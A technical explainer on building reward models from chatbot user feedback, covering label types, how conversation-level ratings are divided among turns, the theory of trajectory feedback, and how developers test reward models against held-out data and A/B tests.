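Training on pairs removes most of this difficulty. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, one for the situation and one for the quality of the response. Both responses in a pair share a situation, so that part cancels out when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Binary cross-entropy doesn't subtract scores this way, so a model can reduce its loss by learning which situations tend to produce hearts, without learning which response is better.

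*WildReward* argues that yes-or-no classifiers such as P[Love] can't serve as reward models because they fail to capture how responses rank. Han and colleagues had tested a version of this claim and reached a more favourable conclusion. They used Anthropic's Helpful data set, a public collection of response pairs in which annotators marked the response they preferred. To imitate user ratings, they randomly kept one response from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. They trained one model on these single responses with binary cross-entropy and another on the original pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained a third with binary cross-entropy but put both responses from each pair in the same batch.

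The researchers then measured how often each model picked the response that annotators preferred in new pairs. The model trained on single responses was about 3% less accurate than the standard one. The gap shrank with more data and was marginal beyond 100,000 samples. Unpaired labels can therefore teach a model to rank responses, contrary to *WildReward*'s claim.

The 3% figure probably understates the loss with real user ratings. The researchers kept one response from each pair at random, so every request had the same 50% chance of a positive label, and the model couldn't learn to predict the label from the request alone. With real ratings, the type of conversation and the user's mood do predict the label, and Nie and colleagues found that their user-signal models relied on both. The labels in the test also came from people who had been asked to compare two responses, whereas users normally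 see only one and seldom react to it.

### Training on star ratings

A star rating contains more information than a yes-or-no label, since it also distinguishes a two from a one. The simplest approach is regression, which trains the model to predict the rating as a number. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled ratings from 1 to 7 so that they lay between 0 and 1, and used the loss

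loss = (σ(score) − rescaled rating)²

This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, although people may not use the scale that way.

Another option is to convert ratings into preference pairs, with the higher-rated response as the winner. Bansal and colleagues found that this often gives different labels from asking people to compare the responses. For human annotators, the two methods disagreed on 58% of pairs. This is less serious than it sounds, because the figure includes pairs that were tied under only one method, and the inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality. But some of the difference was systematic. Annotators sometimes gave a higher rating to the response with more information, then preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

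### Turning follow-up messages into ordered labels

A third option, ordinal regression, uses the order of the ratings without assuming that the steps between them are equal. *WildReward* applied it to levels of satisfaction with single responses, inferred from users' follow-up messages.

The data came from WildChat. The researchers kept only English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that needed images, tools or outside documents. They also removed very short messages and responses, and conversations with more than 20 turns of history. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then took in each request, the chatbot's response and the user's next message, and assigned one of five levels:

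- explicit rejection
- correction of an error
- neutral or unclear
- positive engagement, such as asking an enthusiastic follow-up question
- explicit satisfaction

In the grinder chat, the customer's objection that the website lists 30 days would mark the third response as an error. The request for a courier would probably count as neutral, so the correct answer in the fifth turn would get no credit.

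The classifier was instructed to choose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another label. But when a message was unclear, it could judge the response instead, marking an excellent one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Labels assigned this way reflect a language model's assessment of the response rather than the user's.

The researchers next looked for neutral examples that might hide approval. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it was within two turns of a message on a similar topic that had positive feedback. They judged similarity with a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. When they checked 20 examples by hand, 90% supported the idea, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small. The relabelling added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%.

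After correcting the labels on justified refusals, the researchers discarded the remaining neutral examples, which left about 186,000. The reported increase implies that roughly 55,000 of these, or 30%, were positive, although complaints had outnumbered praise by 17 to 1 in the first analysis of WildChat. Relatively little of the positive data therefore comes from users saying thank you, and much of it depends on how the researchers defined and searched for approval.

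The four remaining levels became labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model, built on Qwen3 language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, estimates three probabilities for each response: that its level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the binary cross-entropy for these three yes-or-no questions:

loss = −Σ [t_k × log(P_k) + (1 − t_k) × log(1 − P_k)], for k = 1, 2, 3

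P_k is the estimated probability that the level is above k, and t_k is 1 if the true level is above k and 0 if not. For a response with a true level of 3, t_1, t_2 and t_3 are 1, 1 and 0. If the model's probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.36 + 0.22, or about 0.69.

The final score adds the three probabilities to the lowest level:

score = 1 + P₁ + P₂ + P₃ = 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8

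This is the average level the model expects. The same probabilities imply a 10% chance of level 1, 20% of level 2, 50% of level 3 and 20% of level 4, which also average 2.8. A response with a 40% chance of explicit rejection and a 60% chance of explicit satisfaction would get 2.8 as well, so the score doesn't show how much users might disagree. It also treats the four levels as equally spaced, which wasn't assumed in the loss.

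This score means the same thing for every prompt, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, so a developer can compare scores across conversations. The method would also suit five-star ratings of whole conversations, with four yes-or-no questions instead of three.

### How clean and recent the labels must be

User ratings contain many mistakes, but a reward model can tolerate some kinds well. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same preference pairs, then trained one model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on all the pairs, with one annotator's label chosen at random for each. On test pairs with unanimous labels, both models picked the preferred response about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. They caution that this experiment concerned how engaging responses were, and that factual tasks may need cleaner labels.

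Random disagreements tend to cancel out over many examples, but errors in the same direction, such as the mislabelled refusals in *WildReward*, don't.

Labels also go out of date as the chatbot and its users change. Nie and colleagues trained a preference model on data up to September 2024. It was right on about 73% of comparisons from that month's batch, but on only 56% to 58% of those from the next three batches. Adding each new batch to the training data brought accuracy on that batch back above 70%, with little loss on the older ones. These figures are for comparisons of responses in logged conversations. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy was lower throughout, and models did little better than chance on batches they hadn't yet trained on.

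## How can one rating be divided among the responses in a conversation?

The same conversation rating can be divided among the responses in many ways, so a developer has to assume something about how the responses produced it. The result depends heavily on that assumption. The simplest methods copy the rating to every response or assign it all to the last one. More elaborate methods train a model to estimate how much each response contributed.

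### Copying the rating, or crediting the last response

Copying the rating to every response mislabels some of them, such as the fifth in the grinder chat. The method relies on these errors averaging out over many conversations. Good responses should appear more often in well-rated conversations, so a model trained on the copied labels should learn to score them higher. MILABOT, an Alexa Prize chatbot, learned to score single responses from whole-conversation ratings in roughly this way.

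Giving the whole rating to the last response assumes that the rating depended on how the conversation ended. That is reasonable if the last response delivers the result, such as a confirmed booking, but not in the grinder chat, where the mistakes came earlier. Thumbs-up ratings already tend to reward goodbyes, and this method strengthens that tendency.

### Crediting changes in the predicted rating

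A third method trains a model to predict the final rating from an unfinished conversation. The developer runs this model after every response and credits each response with the change in the prediction. RUDDER, a reinforcement learning method, works this way.

Suppose the predicted chance of a thumbs-up in the grinder chat starts at 60%, and after each of the six responses it is 60%, 65%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 35%. The six credits, in percentage points, are then 0, +5, 0, −45, +30 and −15. They add up to −25, the total change in the prediction. The fifth response now gets credit for solving the problem. But the third response, which caused the problem, gets no blame, because nothing in the text had yet shown that 14 days was wrong. The prediction fell only after the customer objected, so the fourth response gets all the blame for the mistake.

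The method also needs accurate predictions early in a conversation, when the outcome is still uncertain. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that such long-range predictions are hard to learn and require data from the current policy.

### What the ratings can determine

Return decomposition takes a different approach. It trains a model to give each response a score so that the scores in a conversation add up to the rating:

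loss = (rating − sum of the response scores)²

Suppose one conversation consists of response A followed by response B and is rated 1, and another consists of A followed by C and is rated 0. If the scores of the responses must add up to the conversation's rating, then A + B = 1 and A + C = 0. These equations have infinitely many solutions, including A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 and A = 1, B = 0, C = −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives B − C = 1, so B is 1 above C in every solution.

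A developer needs only this difference to choose between B and C after A, just as only the difference between the scores matters in a preference pair. The developer can't tell from these ratings whether A was good, because A appears in both conversations. Finding out would require a rating of a conversation with a different start, such as D followed by B.

The table applies each method to the example, assuming that B and C follow A equally often and that the predictions are accurate.

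| Method | Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the rating and average | Other differences between conversations average out | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit the last response | The ending decides the rating | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit the change in prediction | Predictions from unfinished conversations are accurate | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Return decomposition | Contributions add up to the rating | any value *a* | 1 − *a* | −*a* |

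All four methods, even copying, rank B above C. With enough data, copying scores each response by the average final rating that followed it, which is a sensible way to compare responses at the same point in a conversation.

Copying the conversation's rating to each response causes a problem when training adds up the scores over a whole conversation. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that a developer can safely reward each response with the change in the expected rating from just before the response to just after it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change the advantage. Using the expected rating itself as the reward can produce a worse policy.

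Rewarding each response with the expected final rating can favour responses that lead to a lower rating. Suppose a chatbot gives two responses per conversation and can start with either a clarifying question or an immediate answer. Conversations that start with an answer always end with a rating of 0.9. Those that start with a question have averaged 0.6, because the old chatbot often handled the user's reply badly, but a good second response leads to a rating of 1. The rewards for the question and a good second response total 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, while those for the answer and its follow-up total 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Training would favour the immediate answer, although it leads to a final rating of 0.9 instead of 1.

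If the reward is instead the change in the expected rating, starting from 0.75, the rewards add up to −0.15 + 0.40 = 0.25 for the question route and 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 for the answer route. Training that optimises the whole conversation therefore favours the question. The usual RLHF set-up optimises one response at a time, so it would favour the immediate answer with either reward.

### When the comparison fails

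The comparison of B and C depends on contributions adding up, but they often don't. Suppose a customer gives a 1 if the chatbot solves the problem and a 0 if it doesn't. Two responses that would each solve the problem alone are worth 1 each, but a conversation containing both still gets a 1, not a 2. One insult might also lead to a one-star rating however helpful the other responses were.

A model can avoid this problem by scoring each response based on everything before it. The second solution would then score 0 because the problem was already solved. But this makes the division even less certain, because a model that reads the whole conversation can always fit the ratings by giving all the credit to the last response.

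The comparison also fails if the conversations differ in other ways. The customer who received C may have been angrier from the start, or the chatbot may have given C mainly to people with harder problems. If the chatbot chose between B and C at random, these differences would average out over many conversations. If more responses follow B or C, the difference in ratings also includes the effects of those later responses.

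In real logs, two customers almost never write the same messages, so exact comparisons like this are rare. The model has to treat similar conversations as if they shared a starting point, and the quality of the credits depends on how well it measures similarity.

### Randomised return decomposition

Ordinary return decomposition has to score every response in a conversation to use a single rating, which is expensive when conversations are long. Ren and colleagues reduced the cost by scoring a random sample of K of the T responses and scaling up the total:

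loss = (rating − (T / K) × sum of the K sampled scores)²

In the grinder chat, T is 6. With K = 2, the sample might contain the third and fifth responses, with current scores of −0.5 and 0.4. Their sum is −0.1, and multiplying it by T/K = 3 gives −0.3. If the developer codes the thumbs-down as −1, the loss is (−1 − (−0.3))² = 0.49.

The scaled total is correct on average, but it varies with the sample. Training can reduce this variation by making the scores within a conversation more alike. Ren and colleagues proved that sampling has the same effect as adding this penalty to the ordinary loss:

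T² × variance of the scores × (1 / K) × (1 − (K − 1) / (T − 1))

For six responses, the part that depends on K is 1 when K is 1, 0.4 when K is 2, and 0 when K is 6. With K = 1, the model must predict the whole rating from each response alone, which is equivalent to copying the rating to every response. With K = 6, the method becomes ordinary return decomposition. The developer can therefore use K to control how evenly the model spreads credit.

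The penalty also determines which set of scores is chosen when many fit the ratings. In the earlier example, a very small penalty would give scores of 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and −0.25 for C. These are the most even of the exact solutions, but the others fit the ratings equally well.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that were learning to move and received a single score after up to 1,000 steps. With K = 64, it generally learned faster and reached better results than RUDDER or a method that copies the score. It also beat a version without the penalty in most tasks, so spreading credit evenly seems to help when labels are scarce. But the researchers had calculated each score by adding up rewards for the individual steps, which guaranteed that the method's assumption of a sum was true.

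### Adding listeners' facial expressions

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied randomised return decomposition to conversation. Its method, GELI (global explicit, local implicit), combined each participant's overall rating with facial expressions during the conversation.

The data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people, which last 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during the conversation. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on 500 conversations and tested it on 50. The model read only text, but a separate classifier watched the listener's face during training. The joint loss was

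loss = λ × decomposition loss + (1 − λ) × expression loss

The decomposition loss is the randomised one above. The expression loss is the squared difference between an utterance's score and its label. The label is 1 if the listener looked happy in response and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Lee and colleagues first checked how closely each model's scores added up to the participants' ratings. Predicting the average rating every time gave a mean squared error of 245. Copying the rating gave 394 and RUDDER gave 286, both worse than predicting the average. Randomised return decomposition reduced the error to 172, and GELI to 177. Without facial expressions, however, the decomposed scores hardly varied between utterances, so they gave little indication of which utterances made a conversation go well, even though their sum helped predict its rating.

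The researchers then used these reward models to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with reinforcement learning. Crowd workers read a dialogue and several possible next responses, and selected every response that met a given criterion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they selected each version's response.

| Source of the response | Likely to make the user feel positive | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
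|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without further training | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on decomposed ratings only | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on facial expressions only | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained with GELI | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |
| The person in the original conversation | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

Training on decomposed ratings alone made Llama 2 worse on all eight criteria in the study. GELI, which adds information about individual moments in the conversation, clearly improved six criteria and left the other two, specificity and making sense, about the same.

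The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues trained each model only once. The low scores for the original human speakers also show a limit of the evaluation, in which crowd workers compared transcribed speech, full of "uh huh" and "yeah", with fluent written text. The workers judged how single responses read, and nobody tested whether people who talked to the GELI-trained model would rate the whole conversation higher.

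### Letting a language model divide the rating

GELI depends on a hand-written rule that a happy face means a good utterance. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaced the rule with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The model received a CANDOR transcript and the listener's final rating, with instructions to divide the rating among the other speaker's utterances as positive, negative or zero credits that add up to the rating.

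One version, LLM-GELI, used only the transcript. A multimodal version added written descriptions of the listener's pitch, gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions. The researchers then trained a small text-only reward model to reproduce the credits, using the squared difference as the loss. They again trained Llama 2 with the resulting scores and compared it with versions trained by the earlier methods. They tested on CANDOR and on ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations that they hadn't used for training.

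| Training of Llama 2 | CANDOR: positive feelings | CANDOR: makes sense | ESConv: positive feelings | ESConv: makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 94.3 | 17.0 | 92.0 |
| Decomposed ratings only | 2.0 | 69.0 | 14.9 | 62.0 |
| GELI | 25.7 | 87.0 | 29.1 | 92.0 |
| LLM-GELI, transcript only | 25.3 | 93.7 | 35.0 | 83.0 |
| LLM-GELI, with listener behaviour | 23.3 | 94.7 | 36.0 | 77.0 |

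On CANDOR, the language model's division worked about as well as GELI on positive feelings and needed no hand-written rule, and the responses made sense more often. On ESConv, it did better on positive feelings, but the responses made sense less often. On a third collection, SODA, the transcript-only version did little better than untrained Llama 2. Ordinary decomposition did badly again.

The paper also reports that the new credits added up to the ratings with an error of 24, compared with 177 for GELI. This is weak evidence that the credits are right, because the prompt included the final rating and instructed o3-mini to match it. Its own credits would have a low error even if it had divided the rating arbitrarily. If the error of 24 instead describes the text-only reward model on new conversations, that model explained about 90% of the variation in how people felt, which would be surprisingly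 high.

Giving o3-mini the rating in advance may also bias how it divides the credit. If the rating is low, o3-mini can pick out a plausible utterance to blame, whether or not that utterance mattered to the listener. The researchers acknowledge that the credits are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

### What one label costs in theory

Theorists call a single score for a whole sequence of actions "trajectory feedback". In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) studied a system that observes only the sum of its rewards at the end of each sequence. They estimated the reward for each action by least squares, as in return decomposition. They also proved a limit on the system's regret, the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. This limit grows with the square root of the number of sequences, so the limit on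 the average loss per sequence halves when the number of sequences quadruples. A system can therefore learn from totals alone, at least with a fixed list of situations and actions.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains less information than a sum. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) extended the guarantees to one yes-or-no label per sequence, assuming that a logistic model generates the labels. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, then worked out how much a system would gain from more frequent labels. They divided each sequence of H actions into *m* equal segments, with one label per segment. With yes-or-no labels, the limit on regret contains the factor

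exp(H × r / 2m)

where *r* is the largest reward a single action can have. For a conversation of six responses with *r* = 1, the factor is about 20 with one label, 2.7 with three labels and 1.6 with a label for every response. For twelve responses and one label, it is about 400. Du and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

The value of a single response can be hard to learn from ratings of whole conversations because the sigmoid function is nearly flat at both ends. If six responses are worth 1 each, their total is 6 and the chance of a thumbs-up is 99.8%. If one of them is worth 0 instead, the chance is still 99.3%, so it would take a large number of ratings to detect the difference. If users rated each response separately, a response worth 1 would have a 73% chance of a thumbs-up, and a response worth 0 would have a 50% chance. The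 problem is worst for conversations that almost always succeed or almost always fail, and much milder when the outcome is uncertain.

When the label is instead a noisy sum, Du and colleagues found that dividing the sequence into more segments hardly helps. This suggests that a detailed score at the end of a conversation could be much more useful than a thumbs-up. Star ratings probably fall between the two, since many users give the maximum of five stars.

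Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same contrast for systems that generalise between situations with shared features. When they let the algorithm choose where to divide each sequence, equal segments gave the best guarantee. A developer who can ask for only a few ratings during a long chat might therefore benefit from spacing them evenly. But the theory doesn't account for how the requests affect users, who, as Efroni and colleagues point out, may become less patient and more negative when a system asks them for more feedback.

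### Why the guarantees may not carry over to chatbots

Jia and colleagues also studied learning from existing logs. They proved that learning from total rewards instead of per-step rewards increases the data needed by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the sequence. Their error bound implies that conversations twice as long may need up to eight times as many ratings for the same accuracy.

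The guarantee also depends on coverage, or how well the logs represent what the new policy will do. The amount of data required grows in proportion to C, the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action to how often the old one does. In a conversation, the situation includes everything written so far. If the new chatbot is twice as likely as the old one to write its preferred response at each turn, C reaches 64 after six turns and 4,096 after twelve. Long conversations may therefore need far more ratings than the polynomial factor suggests, unless the new chatbot stays close to the old one.

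The results are less favourable when a system has to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem in which learning from the final outcome takes exponentially more attempts than learning from a reward at each step. The exponent grows with the number of features that determine the reward. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely. If the reward model wrongly gives a low score to some kind of response, the policy may never try it, so users never give the ratings that would correct the mistake. Both results are worst cases, but RLHF normally fits the reward model first.

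In experiments on mathematics, reward models have worked better when trained on more detailed labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained on a label for each step of a solution with models trained on one label per solution. When each model was used to pick the best of 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did better at every amount of training data tried. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps come from weaknesses in current algorithms, because their theorem rules out a large inherent disadvantage for whole-solution labels when coverage is good. Mathematics is an easier case than conversation, since a labeller can check a step without knowing how a particular user felt about it.

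### Credit for each turn in reinforcement learning

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots to handle emotional situations, such as comforting someone or refusing an angry request. A language model played the user. After each response, it updated two scores from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the chatbot. The final reward depended on the final values of these scores.

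The researchers started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO generates several conversations from the same scenario and compares each final reward with the group's average. Every response in a conversation then gets the same credit, so GRPO copies the outcome to every turn. Zhu and colleagues added a second term:

credit = conversation's credit + 15 × (turn reward − average turn reward in the conversation)

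The turn reward is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. Suppose a conversation has a credit of 0.5 and its three responses have turn rewards of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.01, which average 0.02. Each response's credit is 0.5 plus 15 times the difference between its turn reward and that average, which gives 1.7, −0.55 and 0.35. Subtracting the average keeps the conversation's total credit unchanged. Training discourages the second response because its credit is negative, even though the conversation went well overall.

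Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. A positive score means the simulated user ended in a better state than they started in.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Final reward only | −4.9 |
| Final and turn rewards, without subtracting the average | +10.0 |
| Final and turn rewards, subtracting the average | +22.4 |

Training with only the final reward raised the score by 17.5 points, so one label per conversation was useful even when the algorithm copied it to every turn. Assigning credit to each turn added another 27.3 points. When a different language model played the user, the fully trained model scored +16.6, compared with −23.7 before training, so it had learned more than the habits of one simulator.

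The benefit in this experiment is probably larger than a developer could get by dividing real ratings. The simulator gave two numbers for the user's state after every response, and the final reward was calculated from the same two numbers, so the turn rewards were extra labels that closely matched the outcome. A developer with only a thumbs-down at the end of a conversation would have to estimate the turn rewards, and errors in those estimates would reduce the benefit.

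## How do developers test whether the reward model is right?

Developers test a reward model by comparing its scores with data it wasn't trained on, such as later user reactions, annotators' choices or the results of a live experiment. Some of these tests are much harder than others, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Nearly all the published results are for models that predict reactions to single responses. A model that predicts ratings of conversations would need the same tests on whole conversations.

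### Predicting later reactions

The easiest test is to predict reactions that users gave after the training data ended. The usual measure is AUROC, which *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 later conversations and got an AUROC of 0.85. At the natural rate of one heart per thousand messages, 5,000 responses would include about five hearts, too few for a stable estimate, so the team presumably added hearted responses to the test set, as they had to the training set. This wouldn't distort the result, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of positive examples.

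The two examples in each AUROC comparison usually come from different conversations, so an AUROC of 0.85 may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a chatbot has two equally common kinds of conversation, companionship and homework help. Users react positively to 20% of responses in the first kind and 2% in the second. A reward model's scores depend only on the kind of conversation, with every companionship response getting a 1 and every homework response a 0.

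In 1,000 responses of each kind, companionship has 200 positive and 800 negative examples, and homework has 20 positive and 980 negative. A random positive example therefore comes from companionship 90.9% of the time (200 of 220), and a random negative example comes from homework 55.1% of the time (980 of 1,780). The model ranks the pair correctly when both of these happen:

0.909 × 0.551 = 0.501

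It gives a tie when both examples come from the same kind of conversation:

0.909 × 0.449 + 0.091 × 0.551 = 0.459

The AUROC is about 0.73 (0.501 + 0.459 / 2, counting ties as half), although the model can't rank responses to the same prompt.

More concentrated reactions would raise the AUROC further. If a tenth of a chatbot's traffic received 80% of its hearts, and hearts were as rare as they are on Meta AI, a model that only recognised that tenth would reach 0.85. P[Love] probably detects more than the kind of conversation, but hearts do cluster in a few kinds, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A developer can check how much this clustering inflates the score by calculating AUROC separately within each kind of conversation. The model in the example would then score exactly 0.5 both within that tenth and within the rest of the traffic.

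### Ranking responses to the same prompt

Developers can test the reward model more directly by giving it two responses to one prompt and checking whether it scores the better one higher. Users almost never react to two responses to the same message, so developers use annotators' judgments or questions with known answers to determine which response is better. Han and colleagues report no such test for P[Love] itself. Their ranking experiment used artificial user labels made from annotators' choices.

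*WildReward* tested its model on several public benchmarks against eight older reward models, most of them trained on large collections of preference pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent for the larger, 8-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best older model | Older models ahead of WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 7 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | 5 of 8 |
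| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 1 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | None |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 4 of 8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | None |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 3 of 8 |

The model leads on two of the seven tests and trails clearly on RewardBench. Its largest lead is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length and pick the factually better response. Three of the older models did worse than guessing on that part. The researchers suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, so a model trained on complaints learns to give those answers lower scores.

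That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the results. The language model that assigned the training labels sometimes judged the response itself, so some of WildReward's ability to recognize correct answers may come from that model. WildReward also starts from Qwen3, a more recent base than the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that most of its rivals use, and the comparison includes no Qwen3 model trained on preference pairs. On the PPE test of human preferences, WildReward comes fifth of nine, which is odd for a model trained on the reactions of real users.

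### Whether the model knows when it is unsure

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it gives one response an 80% chance of being better than another, it should be right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

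For *WildReward*, the researchers turned the difference between two responses' scores into a confidence with the formula

confidence = σ(a × difference + b)

They fitted a and b to half of the normal RM-Bench pairs and measured an error of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence is useful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE) but doesn't use it to choose between methods, because after calibration even a model that always outputs the overall average has an ECE of 0. WildReward picks the better response in about 78% of these pairs. A model that was right equally often and always gave 78% confidence would have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help developers decide which of its choices to trust.

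The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The model that always assigns 78% scores 0.17. Another model might assign 95% to half the pairs and 61% to the rest, and be right exactly that often. It has the same overall accuracy and an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.14 because its confidence shows which pairs it is more likely to get right.

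There is some evidence that WildReward is more accurate when it is more confident. When the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half of the pairs remained and accuracy rose to 87%. This implies that accuracy on the other pairs was roughly 70% or slightly less. A developer could send those uncertain pairs to an annotator or a stronger model.

All of this concerns confidence about which response a benchmark counts as better, not whether a predicted chance of satisfaction matches the share of users who are satisfied. Han and colleagues looked at that second kind of calibration for P[Love], but only by checking that the curves "look reasonable".

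### Comparing scores between prompts

A developer who wants to discard every response below some threshold needs scores that mean the same thing for a poem as for a tax question. Tests that compare two responses to the same prompt can't show this, because adding 10 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change how its responses rank.

*WildReward* tested its reward model on 948 responses from conversations held out of training, each labeled by whether the user's next message was positive or negative. It calculated a single AUROC over responses to all the prompts. The model did much better than conventional reward models, which fits with their use of the Bradley–Terry loss, since that loss does nothing to keep scores comparable across prompts.

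The test favours WildReward in two ways. The test labels came from much the same procedure as WildReward's training labels, while the other models had never seen labels of this kind. And because the test mixes prompts, a model can score higher by recognising the kinds of request that tend to draw complaints, as in the companionship and homework example. Good scores on both this test and one that ranks responses to the same prompt would be more convincing than a good score on either alone.

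### Correlation with length and other surface features

Reward models often favour longer responses, so developers check how strongly scores correlate with length. For P[Love], the correlation was 0.10, so length accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. The check seems to have been useful, because when Han and colleagues later trained chatbots on the score, response length changed by no more than 2%.

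A check like this covers only the feature that someone thought to measure. P[Love]'s real problem was that it favored cheerful goodbyes, which have little to do with length. Nie and colleagues therefore track a longer list of features, including emojis, lists and stock phrases such as "I feel like". They compare how often each feature appears in the responses that annotators preferred and in those they rejected, and do the same for responses that the reward model accepts and discards. They add to the list as new habits appear in the chatbot, so they usually start tracking a feature only after it has become a problem.

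### How the test data can mislead

A sensible test can still give the wrong answer if the test data are too similar to the training data. The table shows how large this effect can be for Nie and colleagues' preference models, which learn from annotators' choices. It gives the accuracy of four versions on logged conversations from four batches of data, collected between September and December 2024. Each version was trained on every batch up to the date shown.

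| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A developer who tested the September version only on September's data would have badly overestimated its accuracy in October. Nearly the whole drop in accuracy came with the first unseen batch, whereas a slow drift in tastes would have lowered accuracy a little in October and further by December.

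Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. Some of what the models learned may be specific to a batch, such as the habits of the chatbots that wrote its responses. In either case, a test set should come from a later batch than the training data. The conversations used to test P[Love] came after its training data, but a test soon after training can't show how long the score remains useful.

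Noise in the test labels can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real improvement. Nie and colleagues showed this in their experiment with three annotators per pair by also testing the models on a set with one annotator's label, chosen at random, for each pair.

| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
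| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training added four points on the unanimous labels but about one point or nothing on the single labels. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each pair has a response that most people prefer, the reward model picks it with probability *a*, and a single annotator picks it with probability *c*. If their mistakes are independent, the model will match the annotator's label with probability

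a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

If *c* is 0.75, raising *a* from 0.67 to 0.71 raises the measured accuracy only from 58.5% to 60.5%. This is half the actual improvement, and a small test set can easily miss it. Some pairs may also have no majority preference for the model to learn.

This matters for user ratings because each reaction is a single label from one person, and a developer can't get two more labels from other people in the grinder owner's position. Developers therefore always have to use the noisier kind of test for user-signal models. But people agree most easily when one response is plainly worse, so a test made only of pairs with unanimous labels shows little about how well a model handles close decisions between two good responses.

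### Predicting the results of live experiments

A/B tests provide a stronger check, because they measure what users do when a developer changes the chatbot. Han and colleagues took ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had already been through A/B tests, had them respond to the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged each version's P[Love] scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in the A/B tests.

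With only ten versions, the true correlation is uncertain, but a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. The averages tracked hearts across these versions. Han and colleagues found similarly high correlations for several other user signals, though they warn that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict.

The result applies to whole chatbots, not to single responses. If the ten versions differed mainly in cheerfulness, a model that measured only cheerfulness could predict the hearts each received very well, but it couldn't choose the more accurate of two equally cheerful responses. Han and colleagues recommend using P[Love] to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

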